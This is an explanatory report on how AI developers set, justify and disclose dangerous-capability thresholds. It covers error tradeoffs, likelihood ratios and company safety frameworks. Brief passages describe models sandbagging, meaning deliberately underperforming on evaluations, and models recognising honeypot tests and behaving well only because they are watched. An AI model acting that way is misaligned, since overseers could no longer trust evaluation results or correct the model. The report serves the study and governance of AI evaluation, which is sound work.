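# Who should set and disclose decision thresholds for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

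## What is a decision threshold, and what changes when it moves?

A decision threshold is the point on a scale of evidence at which a decision changes. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug once a patient's blood pressure passes a certain reading. Before each release, the companies that build the most capable AI models test the new model for abilities that could help someone cause mass casualties or cripple infrastructure, then decide whether to release it as it is or add safeguards first. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate mitigation (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Several companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that list the capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

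Arguments about who should set decision thresholds, and what they should publish about them, depend on how thresholds work, which is fairly simple and the same for blood tests and smoke alarms.

### Two kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report on current practice, describes one for biological weapons. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much access raises the success rate. These studies are slow, so developers also use quicker tests. For example, they may compare the new model's score on a set of biology questions with that of an older model they judged safe enough to release.

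A propensity evaluation measures how often a model does something harmful or forbidden. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a system's propensity, what it tends to do, from its capability, what it can do. In a simple propensity test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude 2, the model's responses to four of 328 prompts were rated more harmful than a fixed refusal.

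Both kinds of test give stronger evidence of danger than of safety. A model that fails to break into a computer may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. In its main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a security benchmark. When another group ran the same model with better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Some researchers test propensity with "honeypots", situations in which a model could do harm apparently without anyone noticing. A model that does no harm in a honeypot may simply have recognised the test.

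### Score, test cutoff, capability threshold and risk threshold

People often run together four different things when they talk about an AI model being "over the line".

The score is the test's result, such as four prompts in 328 or 71% of the flaws. It reflects both the model and the test procedure, as in the GPT-4 Turbo case, where the score changed although nobody had changed the model. It also depends on what the testers count. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that Anthropic drew five responses to each of the 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but counted harmful prompts rather than harmful responses. Users receive responses, so they would want to know how often a single response was harmful, but nobody can calculate that from the published figures.

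The test cutoff is the score that the developer takes as a sign of danger. It might be a certain number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, an example from *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025). Somebody has to choose this score, and for some propensities they may have to choose two, because a model can be too cautious for a task as well as too reckless. Romero and colleagues therefore mark their test items with both a lower and an upper limit.

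The capability threshold is a description, usually in words, of an ability that would make the model too dangerous without stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that set one such threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No test measures "significantly help" directly, so the developer has to argue that a certain score indicates it. The developer can leave a safety margin by setting the cutoff below the level at which it expects the danger to begin. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on what the words mean while they design the test, because a dispute at that stage does far less damage than one after the results are in.

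A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, expressed as a probability and a severity. Older industries already use them. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

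A capability threshold stands in for a risk threshold, and imperfectly. The harm a model does depends on how many people would misuse it, who can get access to it and how well defended their targets are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the complaint that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm and often neglect these outside factors. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as a product:

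expected harm = attacks per year × probability that an attack succeeds × harm per success

The risk AI adds is this figure with the model available minus the figure without it. A test of the model provides the most information about the middle term.

Companies sometimes blur the distinction between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI once called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". Google DeepMind's September 2025 cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's April 2025 cyber threshold describes what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well defended targets. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

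People ultimately care about risk, but estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide. That order seems sensible, though it means that several steps of argument separate the number a tester compares with a score from any statement about how many deaths would be too many.

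### Why no cutoff removes both errors

Suppose a test of hacking ability is scored from 0 to 100, and models that are actually safe score 40 on average while dangerous ones score 60. Scores in each group spread out in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, because tests are noisy and equally dangerous models have different strengths. The two curves overlap, so a model that scores 50 could belong to either group.

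A tester who calls every model at or above the cutoff dangerous will sometimes flag a safe model (a false alarm) and sometimes treat a dangerous one as safe (a miss).

| Cutoff | False alarms, as a share of safe models | Misses, as a share of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 50% | 2% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 60 | 2% | 50% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 84% |

Lowering the cutoff from 50 to 40 eliminates most misses but also flags half of all safe models as dangerous. Raising it to 60 has the opposite effect. As long as the curves overlap, the tester can eliminate one kind of error only by giving every model the same verdict.

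*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), by the philosopher Heather Douglas, makes the same point about toxicology. In any given experiment, researchers can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other, and they need a more accurate experiment to reduce both. In the hacking example, a test with half the spread would bring both error rates down to about 2% at a cutoff of 50. But better tests cost money. Douglas cites roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study on 200 rats, which is why toxicologists do not use thousands of them.

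Gekker and colleagues say that missing a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with significant risk. They also say that an overly strict test restricts useful models for no reason and may lose credibility, so that people ignore it when there is a real danger.

### The likelihood ratio and the cheapest cutoff

Choosing among cutoffs requires a common scale for evidence. That scale is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. In the hacking example, a score of 50 is equally probable in both groups, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't favor either conclusion. A score of 60 has a ratio of about 7 because it is about seven times more probable from a dangerous model, while a score of 40 is about seven times more probable from a safe one, which makes its ratio about 0.14.

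The rule for acting on the ratio takes only a few lines to derive. Once the evidence is in, each of the two available decisions has an expected cost:

- Treat the model as safe: P(dangerous | evidence) × cost of a miss
- Treat the model as dangerous: P(safe | evidence) × cost of a false alarm

Treating the model as dangerous is cheaper when

P(dangerous | evidence) / P(safe | evidence) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

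By Bayes' theorem, the left-hand side equals the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds of danger before the test, P(dangerous) / P(safe). Dividing both sides by those prior odds gives the rule. Treat the model as dangerous when

**likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (P(safe) / P(dangerous))**

Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and that a miss would be 90 times as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff is then (1/90) × (0.9/0.1) = 0.1, so the developer should treat the model as dangerous unless the evidence is more than ten times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous.

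With no evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1, well above 0.1, so under these assumptions an untested model counts as dangerous and can't be released until testing brings the ratio below 0.1. Kaur derives the same rule for AI safety tests. Engineers use it too. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) writes it as a limit on the probability of failure after testing, which for these costs is 1 in 91, or about 1.1%.

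On the hacking test, a likelihood ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a score of about 38.5. A cutoff there is very strict, since more than half of all safe models score higher. But suppose 100 of a thousand models are dangerous, and each false alarm counts as one unit of loss and each miss as 90. A cutoff of 38.5 then produces about 504 false alarms and fewer than two misses, for a total loss of about 646. The even-handed cutoff of 50 produces only 143 false alarms but 16 misses, for a total of about 1,571. A cutoff of 30 is too low, with a total of about 769. A developer who finds 504 false alarms intolerable has a better reason to improve the test than to move the cutoff.

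Kaur's calculations show roughly how much testing it takes to get below 0.1. Suppose a model answers all 520 prompts of a benchmark without a harmful response. If "dangerous" means a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and "safe" means 0.5%, this result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which clears the model. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result has a ratio of 0.77, which is almost no evidence either way, and the developer would need about 4,600 prompts to get below 0.1. These calculations assume that the prompts are independent trials, but real benchmarks contain many near-duplicates, so the true requirement is higher.

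Skilled attackers can supply evidence much faster. If a team can draw out the harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failure gives a ratio of 0.11, just short of the cutoff, and a second independent failure lowers it to 0.012. A team that succeeds against 90% of both provides no evidence when it fails, because failure is equally likely either way. The success rate against dangerous models is therefore of little use without the rate against safe ones. Measuring the rate against dangerous models requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

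### Three inputs, one measurement

The rule depends on the evidence, the prior probability of danger and the relative harm of the two errors. Testing provides only the evidence. The table gives the likelihood ratio above which a developer should treat a model as dangerous, for different values of the prior and the relative harm.

| Chance of danger before testing | Miss 9 times as costly | Miss 90 times as costly | Miss 900 times as costly |
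|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |

The cutoff varies by a factor of ten thousand from one corner to the opposite one, though the test results stay the same. Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about release, because one thinks danger is unlikely in this generation of models or that missing it would do less harm.

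Experience with earlier models and expert opinion about how hard the dangerous task is can both inform the prior, but there is no long record of catastrophes to count, and reasonable people will give different figures. When nobody can defend a prior, statisticians can use the minimax rule, which picks the cutoff whose worst case is least bad. In the hacking example, where a miss is 90 times as bad as a false alarm, minimax gives a cutoff of about 36. The cost rule would give the same cutoff to someone who put the chance of danger at about 16%. Minimax therefore still relies on a prior, the least favourable one, which is why the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism".

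How to weigh a miss against a delay is entirely a matter of values. For example, someone must decide how many months of delay to a useful product are as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a terrorist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), discussing thresholds that would trigger outside audits, notes that stakeholders may differ in which error they would rather tolerate. A developer that pays for delays itself while the public bears most of the harm from a miss has an obvious reason to choose a higher cutoff. Kaur shows how the weight given to each error affects the amount of testing needed. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a miss a hundred times worse than a delay needs 915 clean prompts for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1%, and more than 92,000 for one that occurs at 0.01%.

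The formula simplifies by allowing for only two kinds of model and two decisions. Danger comes in degrees, and a developer can also restrict access or run more tests. More options mean more cutoffs, each with its own downsides. The British nuclear limits, for example, include a middle band in which operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

### Inductive risk, and Jeffrey's reply

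The philosopher of science Richard Rudner made a version of this argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

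The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." The idea applies to AI benchmarks as much as to drugs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which machine-learning models poorly predicted people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable could make social policy less effective, while the opposite mistake could harm the people whom an algorithm then misjudges.

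Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a monkey. The evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can serve both of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for the monkey. Jeffrey argued that the laboratory should instead report the probability that the vaccine is free of virus and let each of them decide.

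A developer might offer the same AI model to a few vetted researchers, sell access to the public, or publish it for anyone to download and modify. Missing a dangerous capability would do far more harm in the last case than in the first. An evaluator who reports "below the threshold" has assumed one of these uses without saying so. Reporting a likelihood ratio instead lets whoever is responsible for the release choose the prior and judge how serious each kind of error would be. Forensic scientists have long argued over the same division of labour between the examiner and the court.

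Rudner had anticipated this objection. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept that kind of hypothesis either, but he counted the point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it. Another difficulty was that science does not seem to work this way in practice, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), has since revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that for practical reasons they cannot avoid value judgements in how they communicate their findings.

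Douglas's objection to Jeffrey is more fundamental, because it concerns how scientists produce the probability. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of rat liver in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each examination produced a different count of tumours. In 1990 the seven experts had to settle their disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules based on the result. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign will produce fewer false alarms and more misses than one who calls them all malignant, so somebody has already chosen between these errors before a probability reaches the regulator.

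AI evaluators also face borderline cases when they must decide whether an evasive or half-useful answer counts as harmful. In Kaur's benchmark of 520 prompts, one such decision can change the result. With harm rates of 1% for a dangerous model and 0.5% for a safe one, a model that gives no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and passes, because the ratio is below the cutoff of 0.1. If the grader counts a single doubtful answer as harmful, the ratio rises to 0.15 and the model fails. An official who receives only the ratio cannot tell that the result depended on how someone graded one answer.

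## How do AI developers turn a dangerous capability into a pass or fail cutoff?

Developers set a cutoff through a series of decisions, most of which they make before anyone runs a test. They start with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. They then describe the ability the AI would need, choose tests to serve as a proxy for it, pick a score that will count as a warning, and leave some margin for error, before someone senior signs off.

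OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish much of this chain in their safety frameworks, which they revise often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its second version, and OpenAI promised further changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote it.

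### From a threat model to a form of words

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also be a harm that people could not already cause without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

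The choice of which capabilities get a threshold can matter more than any cutoff. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria, while Google DeepMind has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it calls exploratory. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no threshold for cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing them. A model that was very good at hacking could therefore reach a cyberattack threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic.

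Developers set cutoffs for capabilities rather than harm partly because they need something they can measure. They can test a model's capabilities before release, but the harm it causes also depends on attackers and their targets. Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each of its "critical capability levels" as the minimum capability a model would need to follow one of those paths.

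OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development as well. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the threshold for cybersecurity.

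| Company | Threshold | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biological and chemical | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known weapons |
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help |
| Anthropic (2025) | CBRN-4, the higher of two weapons thresholds | the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states |
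| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | help for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds "expected harm at severe scale" |

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this wording whether a model that breaks into five hardened systems has reached the threshold or would need to break into fifty. "Meaningful", "substantially" and "moderately resourced" are no more precise. Anthropic explained that its higher weapons threshold meant raising a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state programme, but it attached no budget or probability of success. It could have been more specific, as it was in footnotes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which give a well-resourced team "millions of dollars" and put the number of the world's leading specialists in the hundreds.

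The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. The same model will look more helpful against an older baseline, so two companies that define "significant" the same way could still disagree about whether a model's help is significant.

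Thresholds for automated AI research contain more numbers. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company can observe the speed of its own research, but not a biological attack that hasn't happened. Google DeepMind may rely partly on evidence of how much its own work has sped up, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does.

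### Tests, and the effort behind them

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. Each test has a cutoff, which OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". The company sets this level of performance in advance, and a model that meets it may have reached a capability threshold. If the results need checking, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a series of attempts by experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour.

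A cutoff means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better instructions, supplying software tools and training the model further. On one security benchmark, for example, GPT-4 Turbo scored well under 50% with the first testers and over 50% with a team that had better supporting software, so the model would have fallen on different sides of a 50% cutoff.

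Developers try to match what a real attacker could do. OpenAI tests at the highest settings, with the best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it also considers what attackers could achieve by training the model further. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic told testers to assume that attackers might get around the model's safety training or steal the model, and so to test it without that training.

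It is hard to specify in advance how much elicitation effort is enough. Anthropic's original 2023 policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation, but the company dropped this figure in 2024, saying that new research could make such specific methods outdated. A developer that can't match a serious attacker's effort can instead lower its cutoff. If better elicitation would probably add 20 points to a score, a cutoff of 50 after thorough testing is equivalent to about 30 after hurried testing. But the allowance is a guess, and the GPT-4 Turbo case suggests it could be far too small.

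When the cutoff comes from an older model's score, testers have to put equal effort into testing the old and new models, or the difference between the scores will partly reflect the difference in effort. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either finding a method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could do.

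### A biology test, from threat to number

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on the threat of a novice with some basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI divides the process into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Its tests cover sensitive information at each stage, including laboratory troubleshooting, and the model's ability to use relevant tools, for example to order materials online.

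OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't give the scores that count as a warning. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes it for including almost nothing on the tests themselves, so readers have to look for them in the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models. Anthropic acknowledged the same gap in 2025. It proposed comparing what attackers with funding and up to a year could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources available in 2023, but conceded that this was hard to do in practice and that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Instead, it kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

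Suppose, using invented figures, that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, that each has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average. That makes 100 expected deaths a year. If a company decides that its model may add at most 50 more, each group's chance of success can rise to 1.5%, so the cutoff is an uplift of 1.5 times over the internet alone.

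The cutoff depends heavily on assumptions that no test of the model can check. The same limit allows an uplift of 3.5 times if a successful attack kills 200 people, but only 1.05 times if it kills 10,000. If the model's reputation encourages five more groups to attempt an attack, their attempts reach the limit even if the model gives nobody useful help.

Next, the company has to translate the cutoff for the whole attack into cutoffs for particular tests. If an attacker must succeed at all five stages and the chances at each are independent, multiplying the chance of success at each stage by about 1.08 multiplies the overall chance by 1.5. Applying the 1.5 cutoff to each stage separately would allow the overall chance to rise more than sevenfold.

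Uplift is also hard to measure. Testers can't run trials of real attacks, so they use simulated tasks that more people can complete. If 20% of novices succeed at a task unaided, an uplift of 1.5 times would raise that to 30%. With ten people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 19 percentage points, nearly twice the 10-point difference testers are trying to detect. With 500 in each group, it falls to under three points, but a trial that large would be expensive and slow.

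Developers can set the cutoff at the score of human experts on the same questions or, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, at the score of an older model already judged safe. Both methods cost much less than a large trial. Matching the expert score shows that a model can answer the questions as well as experts do, but not whether a novice could act on the answers. Comparison with an older model relies on the earlier judgement being right, and a series of small increases in capability, each acceptable on its own, could add up to a large one.

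### An autonomy test, from threat to number

Anthropic worried that AI systems might speed up AI research so much that new dangers would appear faster than the company could assess them. Its 2025 policy had two thresholds for this risk. A model would reach the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic put at an increase of about 1,000 times in one year in the effective computing power behind the world's best model.

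Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of AI progress in one year, and calculated the cutoff from three estimates of yearly progress between 2018 and 2024. Computing power used in training grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run contributed a further factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35 for one year. Two years of progress is therefore 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

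Anthropic cited published research for the first two estimates but called the third informal. The third estimate has a large effect on the cutoff because the calculation squares it. The cutoff would be about 550 if improvements after training were worth a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, and about 3,500 if they were worth a factor of 5.

A developer can't easily check either threshold each time it finishes a model, so Anthropic used a checkpoint that a model would reach before either one. The checkpoint was whether the model could independently complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. If the model couldn't, Anthropic considered that sufficient to rule out both research thresholds; otherwise, it would begin testing for the thresholds themselves.

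This checkpoint measures tasks by how long they take human experts, but Anthropic used its own judgement to choose two to eight hours and to decide what counts as "a wide range" of tasks. The policy set no pass rate, so if a model completes 20 tasks out of 50, somebody still has to decide whether 40% is enough. The approach also assumes that a model that fails at shorter software tasks could not do a researcher's job. That is plausible for most research work, although a model with uneven abilities might be an exception.

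Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models that reached a similar level of autonomy. In 2024 it made that level a checkpoint instead, because it had concluded that such abilities did not call for stronger safeguards. A revised view of the danger is a legitimate reason to change a threshold, but one that outsiders find difficult to check.

### How much margin to leave

A safety margin has to cover measurement errors and any progress before the next test. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer. If that applies to effective computing power, which Anthropic estimated was growing 35-fold a year, a sixfold gain would take about six months. To cover progress alone, a company that tested every three months would need a buffer of about 2.4 times, and one that tested once a year would need a buffer of 35 times.

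Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine the right size. It asked its staff for informal forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next round. It also lengthened the testing interval, so that a model needed a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months, up from three months, of accumulated improvements in how people used and refined it. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Better tests reduce the margin needed for measurement error, but a longer interval requires more margin for capability gains between tests.

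Google DeepMind leaves a margin by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels. They are meant to warn the company if a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment. The company may adjust them if progress speeds up. It may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable.

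There is a good case for that flexibility, since a warning threshold that every new model crosses soon stops being useful. But it also lets a company move the threshold after seeing which model has crossed it. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't commit the company to publishing the old and new thresholds when this happens, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a change was justified or just suited the company.

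### Who signs off, and who can change the threshold

None of the three companies treats a score above the cutoff as decisive. OpenAI's reviewers also use what the company calls "holistic judgment". In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. The change made the process more adaptable, but the board no longer had a say in which tests were used.

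| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff, in a written capability report | Not named |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Role of the board | A committee reviews decisions; the board may reverse them | Receives the decision and the report before release | Not specified |
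| Who may change the framework | Company leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, on a proposal from the two officers | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without it. The framework states that the group can't "filibuster". Anyone who wants to stop a release over the chief executive's objections therefore has to persuade the board. The staff behind the process also matter. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI said that the team remained.

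Anthropic's 2025 policy made it harder to change a threshold than to decide that a model was below it. The board had to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, and the company had to publish them before they took effect. But when the text was ambiguous, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what it meant. Vague wording therefore gave these two officers some of the board's power, because they could conclude that a model's help was not "significant" without amending the policy.

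Google DeepMind gives the least information about who decides. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the April 2026 changes but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. A reader can't tell from the framework which person or committee would have to say no, though Google DeepMind may well have a rigorous process.

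All three companies also take their rivals' behaviour into account. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and that the company had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk".

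Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception for when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind includes rivals' models among the factors it may consider when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than making a separate exception. It could therefore give weight to a rival's weak safeguards without having to announce it.

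The argument for these provisions is that one company's restraint achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available elsewhere. This is reasonable when considering the risk added by a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, standards could fall across the industry, because each relaxation changes the baseline for the next company. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than its rival limits how far it can relax its own requirements, but doesn't stop the least careful developer from influencing everyone else's.

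### How outside graders scored the frameworks

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined how much twelve companies had committed to. Researchers from the organisation SaferAI scored each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

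| Area | Median score | Score if a company adopted every best practice found among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

Thresholds belong mainly to the second row. The graders wanted each company to state how much risk it would accept, then to pair a measurable warning sign with a measurable standard for safeguards that it would have to meet once the sign appeared. They also wanted safety margins and an explanation of why the safeguards would keep the risk within the limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

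These percentages partly measure how closely a company follows SaferAI's own view of good practice, because the criteria follow a scheme that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had published with colleagues earlier that year. The graders also checked whether commitments were present, without judging their quality. A company that tests carefully would score badly if it wrote vaguely, and good writing would earn a company a better score than it deserved if it ignored its own policy. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

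A company that copied the best existing practice would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. The study suggests that companies can take governance practices from older industries, while some of the methods needed to analyse AI risk are still being developed. That would excuse some of the missing numbers in the thresholds, but it hardly excuses failing to say who makes the decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

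## What do developers decide when the tests cannot settle the matter?

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company, the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Six months later, OpenAI had to decide whether its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Both models scored so high on many of the existing tests that the companies could no longer decide from the scores. They had to rely on other evidence, and on a view about what to do when in doubt.

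### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 staff

Anthropic tested for the junior researcher threshold with "rule-out" evaluations, which set cutoffs low enough that a model scoring below them almost certainly couldn't do the job. A score above the cutoff means much less, because the tests consist of short, well-defined tasks, and a model could complete all of them without being able to manage a month of research. Once every new model scores above the cutoff, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a model close to the threshold from one past it.

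Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes these results:

| Task | Cutoff | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with experimental supporting software) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Carry out scaled-down research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
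| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of test cases | 66% of the complex cases |

Opus 4.6 missed the last two cutoffs, but Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and said it would probably stop using them. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster, and Opus 4.6 beat that speedup only after engineers made experimental changes to the tools around it. This result was a particular worry because the model may have had other abilities that the standard tests didn't draw out.

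Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether better supporting software could let the model replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as zero out of 16.

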